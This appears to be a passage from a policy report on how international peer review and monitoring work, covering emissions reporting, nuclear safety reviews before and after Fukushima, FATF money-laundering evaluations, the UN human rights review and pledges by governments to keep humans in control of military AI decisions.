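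Exposure has had less effect on emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Here too, measured emissions are well above reported emissions. According to EFCTC's *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025), an industry body's summary of a report to the Montreal Protocol's parties, the gap was 10,500–12,500 tonnes in 2022 and 11,400–12,800 tonnes in 2023. It has hardly changed, although scientists, governments and the industry all know about it.

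Atmospheric monitoring was slow and imprecise even for CFC-11. Emissions began to rise in 2013, and the first public report came five years later. The extra gas also had to be detected against a leak of more than 50,000 tonnes a year from old products, so an illegal factory making a few hundred tonnes could go unnoticed indefinitely. For the same reason, nobody can confirm that the cheating has stopped completely. NOAA's factsheet puts emissions in 2019 at between 2,000 and 24,000 tonnes above what old products alone should have released. More stations would help to locate any future source, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 15 July 2021* (2021) describes a pilot project led by the European Union to find sites for them.

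### National reports under the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own climate target and must report on its progress. Greenhouse gas emissions are harder to check with air measurements than CFC-11 emissions. Plants, soils and oceans exchange far more carbon dioxide with the atmosphere than people emit, so an error in one country's figures is hard to distinguish from natural changes. A few countries, including Britain and Switzerland, still compare their reports with air measurements. These comparisons work better for some industrial gases and methane than for carbon dioxide.

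Governments instead calculate most of their emissions from statistics. They multiply the amount of an activity by an emission factor, an estimate of the gas released per unit of activity. A country that burns 10 million tonnes of coal and assumes 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of coal reports 24 million tonnes. If its coal actually releases 2.2 tonnes, it has overstated its emissions by 2 million tonnes. An outsider can check the coal figure against energy and trade statistics, and the factor against international guidelines.

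Every two years, countries must submit a transparency report containing this inventory and an account of progress towards their targets. The poorest countries and small island states may submit at their discretion. A team of experts then reviews the report. Governments nominate the experts, but they serve in a personal capacity. They work from documents or visit the country, question its officials and list areas for improvement. Other governments can then send written questions, which the country answers before a public session where it presents its report and takes more questions.

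The agreement requires all of this to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of national sovereignty. If a country fails to submit a required report, a committee can talk to the government, help it find support, recommend a plan and publish a finding of fact, but it cannot impose a penalty. The peer reviews of money laundering controls, by contrast, can have financial consequences.

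The first reports were due on 31 December 2024. Around 85 of the 195 parties filed by then, and the total passed 100 during 2025. A late report is weak evidence of bad faith, because many developing countries had never produced such a detailed inventory and some were still waiting for money or staff. The first expert reviews and question sessions took place in 2025. It is too early to tell whether these have improved the data, because the second reports are not due until the end of 2026.

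Older climate reviews suggest that outside review can lead a country to improve its reporting. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding targets for industrial countries, expert teams examined national inventories every year. In 2008 a review found that Greece lacked a reliable system for compiling its inventory, and the treaty's compliance committee suspended it from emissions trading. Greece reorganised the system and regained its trading rights within about seven months. Reviews under the Paris Agreement carry no such penalty, but governments that want better statistics will probably accept the reviewers' advice anyway, much as Morocco and Kyrgyzstan accepted advice on their laws on dangerous germs.

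### Accurate reports of weak promises

Better inventories would not make the targets more ambitious. The Paris rules forbid reviewers to judge whether a country's target or domestic policies are adequate. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year and promises to stay below 120 million, which Downs and colleagues would call a promise without depth. It can accurately report 115 million, pass its review and meet its target while its emissions grow by 15%.

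An accurate report does not force a government to meet a demanding target. Canada promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level. Its own inventories, which had been through review, showed that emissions had instead risen well above the 1990 level, and nobody seriously disputed the figures. In December 2011 Canada announced that it would leave the treaty.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement for the second time. It submitted its first transparency report in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. President Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026, so the country has no duty under the agreement to file a second report. Other governments no longer have a US target to hold the country to or a formal occasion to question it.

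The United States had begun to report less before its withdrawal took effect. In April 2025 the government missed the deadline for the annual inventory required by the UN climate convention, the older treaty on which the Paris Agreement rests. Officials had already compiled the inventory, and the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, obtained it through a freedom-of-information request and published it in May. That September, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to end most of the programme under which large industrial sites report their own emissions. Outsiders can still estimate American carbon dioxide emissions fairly well from fuel statistics, but they would have much less data on individual factories if the programme ended.

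## Nuclear safety: peer review before and after Fukushima

The Convention on Nuclear Safety gives reviewers more freedom than the Paris Agreement does. Governments may criticise almost any aspect of one another's reactor safety, but the treaty gives them few fixed standards to judge it by. Hardly any government wants a dangerous reactor, so reviewers mostly have to find weaknesses that a government has overlooked or put off fixing, and rarely have to detect lies.

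### A duty to report, with few numbers

Governments concluded a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. They did not conclude a treaty on preventing accidents until 1994. That treaty entered into force in October 1996 and covers civil nuclear power plants on land.

The treaty contains no binding detailed technical standards. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1993), a report by the US Congress's audit office on an early draft of the treaty, this was meant to attract wide support, particularly from countries with Soviet-designed reactors that lacked basic safety features. Strict standards might have kept out those countries, whose reactors caused the most concern abroad.

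The *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published by the IAEA, asks each party to take "appropriate steps" on most subjects. One such step is to separate its nuclear regulator effectively from any body that promotes nuclear energy. But the treaty does not define how much separation is enough, and it sets no figure for an acceptable risk of a meltdown or for the flood a plant must withstand. The duty to report is more precise. Before each review meeting, every party must submit a report on what it has done to carry out each obligation.

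### One review cycle

The parties normally meet every three years. The latest cycle ended in Vienna in April 2026.

| Step | Date | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| National report | Due 1 September 2025 | The report, from 90 days after the meeting, unless the state objects |
| Written questions from other parties | Due 15 December 2025 | Whatever a state chooses to release |
| Written answers | Due 16 March 2026 | Whatever a state chooses to release |
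| Discussion in country groups | Five days in April 2026 | Nothing, because the debates are confidential |
| Summary report | 24 April 2026 | The full text |

A national report describes the country's laws, regulator and plants, and its response to criticism from earlier reviews. Other governments read it and send questions. At the meeting, the parties split into seven groups, each including countries with large, small and no nuclear programmes. Each country presents its report to its group and answers further questions. The group then agrees on a review of that country by consensus, so the country has a say in its own assessment. According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), 79 parties gave presentations, or two to three a day for each group.

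The groups commended 22 "good practices" and 207 "areas of good performance". They also recorded 164 "challenges" and made 57 "suggestions", fewer than one per country that presented. These totals are a poor measure of safety because, as the parties noticed, some groups judged differently from others.

Only 12 national reports were on the IAEA's public website at the time of the meeting. The IAEA publishes the rest unless the state objects, a rule that favours openness more than the one for biological weapons returns. Even so, outsiders can usually read what a government claims about its reactors but not how other governments criticised those claims. The reviewers also depend on those claims. According to an IAEA summary, the parties at one meeting noted that the review had to rely on the accuracy and completeness of each country's own information.

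### Missions by invitation

The IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), which is separate from the convention, has offered governments peer reviews of their nuclear regulators since 2006. The convention's reviews cover every party and take place in Vienna, mostly on paper. An IRRS mission visits one country at its request, interviews officials and compares what it finds with the IAEA's safety standards, which are far more detailed than the convention. The host agrees to the scope in advance.

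Japan invited such a mission in June 2007. Ten experts from nine countries, led by the head of the French regulator, spent six days there with IAEA staff. They received a self-assessment from the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), Japan's main nuclear regulator, and watched an inspection at a power plant. Their report, the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), describes the service as a way for regulators to learn from one another.

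NISA was attached to the energy agency within the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The reviewers nevertheless called NISA "effectively independent" of the energy agency, noting that the law required the minister to put safety first in any conflict. They suggested only that legislation could make this independence clearer. But NISA still answered to the minister, who oversaw both agencies and had conflicting duties to promote nuclear power and regulate it.

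The reviewers were firmer about a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, which double-checked NISA's licensing work and wrote safety guides that NISA then applied. They found that the agencies' responsibilities "seem intertwined" and recommended that Japan clarify the roles of NISA and the commission. They also thought NISA moved its officials between jobs too often for them to build expertise. But overall, they praised Japan's legal framework as comprehensive and commended the government for continually improving it.

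### A follow-up that never took place

About two weeks after the team left, an earthquake damaged Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a nuclear plant it had visited. NISA spent much of its time over the next few years on earthquake safety checks. *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, from the government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, traces what happened to the reviewers' advice.

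The IAEA's guidelines call for a follow-up mission after about two years. In August 2009, NISA invited one for February 2010. In November it asked to postpone it, and the IAEA agreed. Officials told the inquiry that they had made little progress on the 2007 findings and wanted to wait until they were confident they could respond. They expected to resolve most of the issues in two or three years. NISA had not sent a new invitation when the tsunami struck on 11 March 2011.

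Japan thus put off the follow-up because it had not done the work the follow-up was meant to check. Spain had its first review a year after Japan's but had already invited its follow-up. The inquiry also noted that Japan's review, unlike those of eight other countries, did not use the IAEA's standard on preparing for nuclear emergencies.

### What the inquiries found

The tsunami flooded the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant and destroyed most of its emergency power supply and its seawater cooling pumps. Fuel melted in three reactors. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off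 all power, and that NISA, one of the regulators, knew TEPCO had taken no measures against this. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator served the company it was supposed to control.

The government's Investigation Committee used milder language. Its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) concluded that NISA had not sufficiently fulfilled its role, and that the regulators had known they needed to review national rules against the IAEA's standards but had mostly failed to do so.

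### Did the reviewers miss the weakness?

In 2007 an IAEA team asked Japan to clarify its regulators' roles but considered NISA's independence adequate. The reviewers misjudged the arrangement that the parliamentary inquiry later condemned, probably because they gave too much weight to what the law said. Press accounts after the accident suggested instead that Japan had ignored a clear warning. In June 2011 an IAEA team called for Japan to ensure that its regulators were independent and had clear roles, and *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (The Japan Times, 2011) claimed that the IAEA had given the same advice in 2007, which was true only of the advice on roles.

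The foreign reviewers did not identify the danger from tsunamis in their main findings. Their mandate was to examine how Japan regulated its nuclear plants, and it did not include working out how high a wave each plant could survive. They would probably have learned of the problem only if Japanese officials had raised it.

On other points, the reviewers saw weaknesses but could not make anyone fix them. Besides the unclear roles, they criticised Japan's inspections of its plants. A Japanese regulator, Masakazu Shima, acknowledged in the news report *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016) that Japan had never acted on this criticism. But following the 2007 advice might not have prevented the accident. Deciding which agency writes the safety guides would not in itself have produced a sea wall, although a stronger regulator might have ordered TEPCO to build one.

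Reviewers from the nuclear industry did no better. In 2008 the World Association of Nuclear Operators, through which power companies review one another, found that TEPCO's headquarters had no policy document clearly setting out its safety culture. TEPCO then adopted seven principles, handed out a booklet about them and trained its staff. In October 2010, five months before the accident, a follow-up team gave the company the top grade for progress on safety culture. The team had checked whether TEPCO responded to the earlier criticism, which was easier than finding out whether managers would spend money to guard against an unlikely disaster.

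The parties to the convention had also reviewed Japan in April 2008. Because their debates are confidential, outsiders do not know whether any government questioned NISA's place in the economy ministry.

Japan replaced both bodies in 2012 with a new regulator outside the economy ministry. A 2016 mission found that the regulator had shown independence and transparency, but asked for more technical competence (IAEA, 2016). It also repeated earlier criticism of inspections, with nearly the same advice, which the accident had made much harder to ignore. This time Japan changed the law, and a new inspection system began in 2020.

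### The European stress tests

Two weeks after the tsunami, leaders of the European Union (EU) asked for a safety check of all the EU's nuclear power plants. Operators had to work out what would happen to each plant in earthquakes and floods worse than it was designed for, and how long it could cope without electricity or cooling water. National regulators checked the answers and wrote country reports. In early 2012, teams of experts from other countries and the European Commission reviewed these reports and visited each of the 17 countries taking part, which included Switzerland and Ukraine.

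Every operator had to answer the same questions, so reviewers could compare plants in a way they could not under the convention's general duties. They found, for example, that operators at four reactors would have had less than an hour to restore essential safety functions after losing all power or cooling. The European Commission concluded that nearly all plants needed improvements and estimated the cost at €10–25 billion. Each country then drew up an action plan, which the others reviewed in 2013 and again in 2015.

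The reviewers still relied heavily on the operators' own calculations, and at first they visited only one plant in each country. Governments dealt with the risk of terrorist attacks separately and largely in secret. But a common set of questions, a published answer for each plant and a plan with dates made it much harder to postpone the work quietly. In 2014 the EU legally required its members to take part in a peer review on a chosen safety topic at least every six years.

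### The Swiss amendment

Switzerland tried to add a firmer standard to the convention. It proposed that parties design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that would contaminate land outside the site for a long time. Parties would also have had to apply these objectives to existing plants to identify and carry out improvements. In 2014 the required two-thirds majority of the parties at the review meeting sent the proposal to a diplomatic conference.

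The United States and Russia were among the amendment's opponents. American officials argued that ratification would take years and leave the parties with different obligations, since an amendment takes effect only after three quarters of all parties ratify it, and then binds only those that have. This was a real difficulty, but the clause on existing plants could also have required countries with many old reactors to pay for expensive changes.

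At the conference in February 2015, the parties failed to agree on the amendment and instead adopted by consensus the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is not legally binding. For new plants, it sets an objective similar to the Swiss one. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements "in a timely manner". Each government decides what counts as practicable and timely. At the 2026 meeting, the parties reaffirmed the declaration and agreed that national reports, which governments write about themselves, confirmed "continued alignment" with it.

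### Who took part in 2026

Of the convention's 98 parties, 87 attended the 2026 meeting. Thirteen parties (13%) submitted no national report, a much better record than for the annual biological weapons declarations. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, so little information about reactors was missing. Another 11 parties submitted their reports late, including China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets. Iran, which has a nuclear power plant at Bushehr, has not joined the convention.

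Governments asked 5,481 written questions and answered 96% of them on time. Only 79 went unanswered, but three countries answered none of the questions they received, including Bangladesh, which was building its first nuclear plant. A third of the parties asked no questions. The parties acknowledged that a "relatively high number" of them had only partly met their review obligations, a problem that the presidents of earlier meetings had also noted.

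The meeting was less direct about the war in Ukraine. The summary report says that "one Contracting Party" could not fully meet its obligations because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict. This refers to Ukraine and the Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian forces have held since 2022, but the passage names neither Ukraine nor Russia. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) openly blamed Russia for preventing Ukrainian regulators from doing their job, but the summary needed Russia's agreement too because it was adopted by consensus.

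### Candour, politeness and pressure

Defenders of the convention argue that governments have a strong common interest in avoiding accidents. Fukushima supports this argument, since Germany closed eight of its own reactors within months of the accident in Japan. Experts who share this interest may speak more freely in private. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report of the 4th Review Meeting of the Contracting Parties* (2008) describes "frank and open discussions", though this is the participants' own assessment. Most governments that answered a survey for GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010) thought the convention had strengthened safety. This is some evidence of gradual improvement, but a government that answered otherwise would have been admitting that its own participation had achieved little.

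Critics find the reviews too polite. VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator, announced in *Lithuania's success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that all the participants in the country's 2026 review had agreed it was properly fulfilling its obligations. The verdict may well be correct, but readers cannot see the discussion behind it. Critics also complain that nobody follows up, which is slightly unfair because each country has to respond to earlier criticism in its next report. But the country writes that report itself, three years later.

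Half of the governments that answered GAO's survey said the convention was less useful because national reports lacked performance measures. Such measures would help only if somebody checked them. TEPCO had put the chance of a tsunami larger than Fukushima Daiichi was designed for at roughly one in 10,000 a year, or about 0.4% over 40 years, and concluded that the risk was not high. That figure would have looked reassuring in a national report unless a reviewer questioned the earthquake records behind it, which covered only about four centuries.

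The Soviet-designed reactors that negotiators had in mind in the early 1990s are a better test of what makes governments act. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria have since closed their oldest or most worrying ones, including Lithuania's two Chernobyl-type reactors. Peer reviewers had drawn attention to these reactors for years, but the governments agreed to close them because the EU made it a condition of membership.

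## Money laundering and human rights: peer review with and without a financial penalty

The European Union could get old reactors closed because the governments running them wanted something it could offer. Reviewers of money laundering controls have similar leverage, because foreign banks and investors take note of their findings. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments set up in 1989, issues 40 recommendations on how to stop criminals from disguising the origin of their money and how to cut off funds for terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The recommendations are not legally binding, but experts from other governments check how well each country applies them, and FATF publishes the names of countries with serious weaknesses. The United Nations also runs a peer review of every member's human rights record, but a government that does badly in it faces little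 beyond embarrassment.

### From questionnaire to rating

A full evaluation takes up to 18 months. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, a country counts as compliant only if it can prove to the other members that it is. FATF (2024) describes each step for its own members in the procedures for its current round. Regional bodies evaluate most other countries in much the same way.

At least seven months before the visit, the government fills in a questionnaire about changes to its laws. About three months later it sends evidence of results, such as statistics and case studies. FATF meanwhile asks other governments how helpful the country has been to their investigators. Their comments give the reviewers some evidence that the country does not control, although the country can read and answer them.

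FATF's president appoints the reviewers, usually five or six experts in law, finance and police work. The country under review has no say in the choice, unlike the hosts of most visits to biological laboratories. The team first reviews the country's laws on paper against FATF's recommendations, then spends 13 to 16 working days in the country. The government drafts the programme for the visit, but the team can ask for more meetings and can talk to bankers without an official in the room. It has no power to search offices or seize records.

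The team gives two sets of ratings. One grades the law on each of the 40 recommendations, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". The other grades results in 11 areas, from "high" to "low". If a country requires its banks to report suspicious payments but the police never read the reports, it can do well on the first set and badly on the second. FATF used to concentrate on laws, but it now treats results as the main part of an evaluation because good laws had proved insufficient.

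The government comments on two drafts and meets the team to argue about them, but the team decides on the text and the ratings it will propose. FATF's members then debate the report in a plenary meeting. They can overrule a finding only by consensus, and the country under review has no vote. This reverses the rule in the nuclear safety reviews, because a country needs every other member to agree before a bad rating is removed.

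A country can't easily escape the review by delaying either. If it misses its deadlines, the team can finish the report with the information it has, and FATF can publicise the delay. The report normally appears about two months after the plenary. Under the rules FATF (2022) adopted for this round, the country then has three years to deal with the main faults before it faces further measures.

### Why banks care about a list

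FATF can put countries with the worst results on a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", commonly called the grey list. Each country on it has agreed to an action plan with deadlines. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 countries and territories in June. FATF removed four in October and added none, which leaves 18. A separate blacklist names North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

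Côte d'Ivoire was one of the four. FATF had listed it in October 2024 for weaknesses in detecting and preventing illicit payments. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), the government strengthened its supervision of banks, made it easier to find out who owns a company and prosecuted more money laundering cases. In June 2026 FATF accepted that the country had largely carried out its plan, then sent a team to check that the reforms were working before taking the country off the list.

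Grey-listing does not forbid any transaction. American banks do not have to make extra checks on every customer from a listed country, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), but they must assess the risk that the country's banking system poses. Suppose a New York bank earns $200,000 a year by handling payments for banks in a small country. If it estimates a 0.1% chance each year of a $50 million fine over those payments, the expected fine is $50,000 a year and the business is worth keeping. If grey-listing leads it to raise that estimate to 0.5%, the expected fine rises to $250,000, and the bank would do better to close the accounts or charge more for them.

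The bank does this for its own benefit, which avoids the usual problem that punishing an offender also hurts the punisher. Pressure can start before a country is on any list. FinIntegrity, a consultancy, reports that financial firms now use the evaluation ratings in their country risk scores. Local businesses that face extra checks abroad then have a reason to lobby their government for reform.

### Does listing work through the market?

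*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) tested this account by comparing how listed and unlisted countries changed their laws. Listed countries were more likely to make terrorist financing a crime in the way FATF recommends. Morse attributes this to banks and investors, who can restrict access to capital when they trust FATF's judgement and when countries compete for their money. The legal change is not very surprising, since a country usually has to pass the missing laws to get off the list, and it is not evidence that less dirty money moves through the country afterwards.

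*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper covering 89 emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017, estimates that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. It uses machine learning to select which economic and political indicators to hold constant when comparing countries. But if FATF tends to list countries when investors are already losing confidence for other, unmeasured reasons, part of the estimated loss would have happened anyway.

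A before-and-after comparison at the date of listing could also understate the damage. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study published by the Inter-American Development Bank, notes that firms may adjust during the evaluation, months before the listing, and the comparison would miss any damage done by then.

*FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, a conference draft by Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), reports results that cast doubt on the market explanation. Governments may instead react to the embarrassment, or to an exaggerated fear of losing investment. The evidence that listing changes laws is therefore stronger than the evidence about why it does. If governments are reacting to an exaggerated fear, FATF's threat will weaken as they learn that listing does less damage than they expected.

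### Thousands of requests for an anonymous company

A shell company can hold money or property but has no real business. If nobody records who owns it, the police can't trace the money to a person. International standards therefore require firms that set up companies to find out who their customers are. In 2011 and 2012, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether these firms did so.

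For their report, *Global Shell Games*, the researchers posed as customers who wanted an untraceable company and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries. As Sharman explained in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014), they used 21 fictitious identities. Some seemed harmless, while others had the profile of a corrupt official or somebody raising money for terrorists. The researchers assigned the versions of the email at random, so that differences in the replies could be attributed to the wording and not to the kind of firm. They compared each reply with what the standards require.

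In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all. These figures may overstate the share of all firms that would break the rules, because many firms never answered, and some of those may have been refusing a suspicious customer. The firms that replied had also only made offers by email, not set up companies. Even so, someone who wanted an anonymous company only had to keep writing to firms until one agreed.

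Firms complied with the rules less often when the customer's email offered to pay extra, according to *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014). They replied less often to customers with a high risk of corruption, but were also less careful to follow the rules with them. Mentioning international law had no significant effect overall.

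The most awkward result for FATF in *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) was that firms in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, complied significantly less than firms in developing countries or tax havens. Firms in tax havens complied the most and did respond to a mention of international law. One likely reason is that they had already been under pressure. FATF's first blacklist, in 2000, named 15 places, including the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Panama. If so, the experiment is evidence that listing can change firms' behaviour as well as laws, but also that the countries that wrote the rules had applied them less strictly at home.

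It also shows a limit of judging compliance by reading laws. A government can copy a recommendation into law and get a good rating for it while company agents carry on as before. Conversely, many American agents who failed the test broke no federal law, because the United States had not made the standard binding on them. The researchers did this by email, without anyone's consent, so the method is a cheap source of independent evidence wherever private firms have to carry out a government's promise.

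The banks that are supposed to punish careless countries may be careless about their own customers. The same researchers later approached thousands of banks and other intermediaries, and ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* reports that many were still willing to accept high-risk customers. Banks can enter a list of countries into their software much more easily than they can work out which customers are criminals.

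### The human rights review

The UN created the Universal Periodic Review in 2006, when it replaced its human rights commission with the Human Rights Council. The commission had a reputation for singling out some states and sparing others, so the review covers all 193 UN members, each about once every four and a half years.

| | FATF evaluation | Universal Periodic Review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | A small team of trained experts | Diplomats from any UN member that wants to speak |
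| Evidence | Questionnaire, visit, comments from other governments | The state's report, UN documents, submissions from campaign groups |
| Main event | About three weeks in the country and a plenary debate | A session of three and a half hours in Geneva |
| Result | Ratings and required actions | Recommendations that the state may accept or merely "note" |
| If the state stays away | The team can finish without it | The council postpones the review |

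Diplomats speak for their governments, so relations between governments affect their reviews. Terman and Byun (2021), in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, used the record of these sessions to see who criticised whom, and for what. They found that states raise sensitive subjects, those that threaten a government's power and legitimacy, mainly with their adversaries, and turn to safer topics with their friends. An ally might recommend better services for disabled people and leave a rival to raise the torture of opposition leaders. This pattern is more complicated than the common view that states condemn their rivals and spare their allies whatever the violation.

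The number of recommendations a state receives from its allies is a poor measure of how frank they were. But allies' criticism still has value, because governments accept it more readily than the same criticism from other states. A government can easily dismiss a rival's complaint about torture as hostile, even if the complaint is accurate.

The review seems to have some effect even without a penalty. The council drew lots to decide the order of the first reviews, which allows a fairly clean comparison between states reviewed early and those reviewed later. This comparison suggests that being reviewed leads governments to grant more amnesties to political opponents. The amnesties benefit the prisoners, but a government can release a few people without changing the laws under which it arrested them.

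Further evidence comes from human rights treaties, under which states report to committees of independent experts instead of to other governments. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons (2019) scored the quality of states' reports over the years under the Convention Against Torture and compared it with how widespread torture was. States that engaged more seriously in the process later had less torture. Creamer and Simmons trace the effect to domestic politics: local groups write their own reports, newspapers cover the review and members of parliament take up the findings. A companion article, *The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019), adds that officials learn from preparing reports, as diplomats said of the biological weapons returns.

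Governments that already intend to reduce torture probably also write better reports, and no statistical method can entirely separate the effect of reporting from the effect of that intent. The explanation also depends on people at home being free to use the report, so there is much less reason to expect an improvement in a country without independent newspapers or a functioning parliament.

### An empty chair in Geneva

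For most of its history, the Universal Periodic Review had almost perfect attendance. Israel missed its review in early 2013 but took part ten months later. The Insider (2026), a Russian news site, mentions two other disruptions. Haiti asked for a postponement in 2010 because of its earthquake, and Nicaragua went through its review in 2024 but then refused to attend the meeting to adopt the results.

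The United States submitted no national report and sent nobody to its review on 7 November 2025. The UN Human Rights Council called on it to cooperate and set a new date, 10 November 2026, but the United States did not attend then either. The council expressed regret and chose a third date, between 18 and 29 January 2027. According to dpa-AFX's *US Declines To Take Part In UN Human Rights Review* (2026), no other UN member has completely refused to take part in a round of reviews.

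The State Department argues that taking part would lend support to a council it considers biased and "irredeemable". Fakti's *UN postpones review of human rights in the US* (2026) reports that campaign groups had sent nearly 200 submissions on subjects such as migration and racial discrimination. Other governments have not questioned American officials about them in public. A Western diplomat quoted in TRT World's *US becomes second country, after Israel, to boycott mandatory rights review* called the first absence "a blessing in disguise for nervous NATO allies".

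Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) warns that other states may now treat the review as optional. It calls for the UN's human rights chief to brief the council on the United States in March 2027 whether or not Washington cooperates. This would bring the procedure a little closer to FATF's, in which an absent government loses its chance to respond to the report but does not stop it.

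### What the penalty adds, and who pays it

The long record of good attendance suggests that governments will take part in a peer review without the threat of a penalty. The penalty matters more afterwards, when reviewers want a government to do something expensive or unwelcome. A state can "note" a recommendation on human rights and wait four and a half years for the next review. A country on the grey list has deadlines, and its banks and importers have reason to complain until it meets them. Part of the difference may lie in the subject, since giving up the power to jail opponents is harder for some governments than acting against money laundering is for most.

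The financial penalty can be too heavy for the poorest countries. Reviewers have rated 84% of the results they assessed in the least developed countries as low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Many of these governments lack investigators, computers and trained judges, and losing foreign investment will not help to pay for them. Chayes and Chayes recommend money and technical help for this kind of failure. The penalty also harms people who have no influence over the police or the courts, such as a trader whose payments take longer or a family that depends on money from abroad. *International Institutions and Spillover Effects* links anti-money-laundering standards to large banks' withdrawal from parts of the world, and notes that about a third of trade depends on bank finance.

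FATF has recognised the problem. Since late 2024 it has normally kept the least developed countries out of the process that leads to listing unless it sees a significant risk. In October 2026 its members also agreed to tailor assessments to countries with little capacity, as The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports. But Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen are still on the grey list.

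The penalty's force depends on who controls the market. FATF's members include the United States, Britain, Japan, China and the largest economies of the EU, and most international payments pass through banks that they regulate. A small country can't replace those banks, and investors can easily do without it. The reverse is true of the biggest members. FATF has grey-listed members, including Turkey and South Africa, but never a G7 country. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but has put it on neither the grey list nor the black list, despite Ukraine's requests. Anyone who wants to certify countries' AI regulation on FATF's model would have to find a market that states depend on to a similar degree.

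In 2016 FATF rated the United States non-compliant on information about who owns companies, the weakness that the shell-company experiment had exposed, and gave it the lowest grade for results in that area. It did not list the country. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the rating in 2024. A year later the Treasury exempted all domestic companies. At the end of October 2026, less than two weeks before the Americans stayed away from Geneva for the second time, FATF's members approved a new evaluation of the United States, which they plan to publish in December.

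## AI pledges between governments: human control of weapons and warning of incidents

FATF can put a country with lax controls on a list that banks consult. Governments have no comparable way to enforce their promises to one another about military AI, or about giving warning when an AI system causes damage abroad. Most of these promises are a sentence or two long, and the latest one on human control became public through a television interview.

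### Who decides to use a nuclear weapon

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised, in a joint paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means that a person must assess warnings of an attack, as well as decide whether to launch. Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet duty officer with that job on 26 September 1983, when satellites reported five American missiles in flight and he judged the report to be a false alarm. He had no say over a launch, but he decided what to tell his superiors.

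Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise in Lima two years later. According to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A government could keep this promise and still give software Petrov's job of judging whether a missile warning is real. But the statement included China, which had not joined the 2022 paper.

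Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions from the interview: humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI may not act autonomously in "major military actions", and nobody launches a "major military operation" without human involvement. The first would cover a drone choosing which lorry to hit, while the other two might not.

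| Promise | Where it appears | What it covers | What humans must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Joint conference paper | Nuclear use, including the information behind a decision | Keep control and stay involved |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | White House readout | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Keep control |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 | Bessent's interview | "Any" military decision, or only "major" operations | Be involved |

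The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, but requiring humans to be "involved" is weaker than requiring human "control". An officer who approves 200 targets in ten minutes is involved in every strike but has an average of three seconds to consider each one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions are left to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

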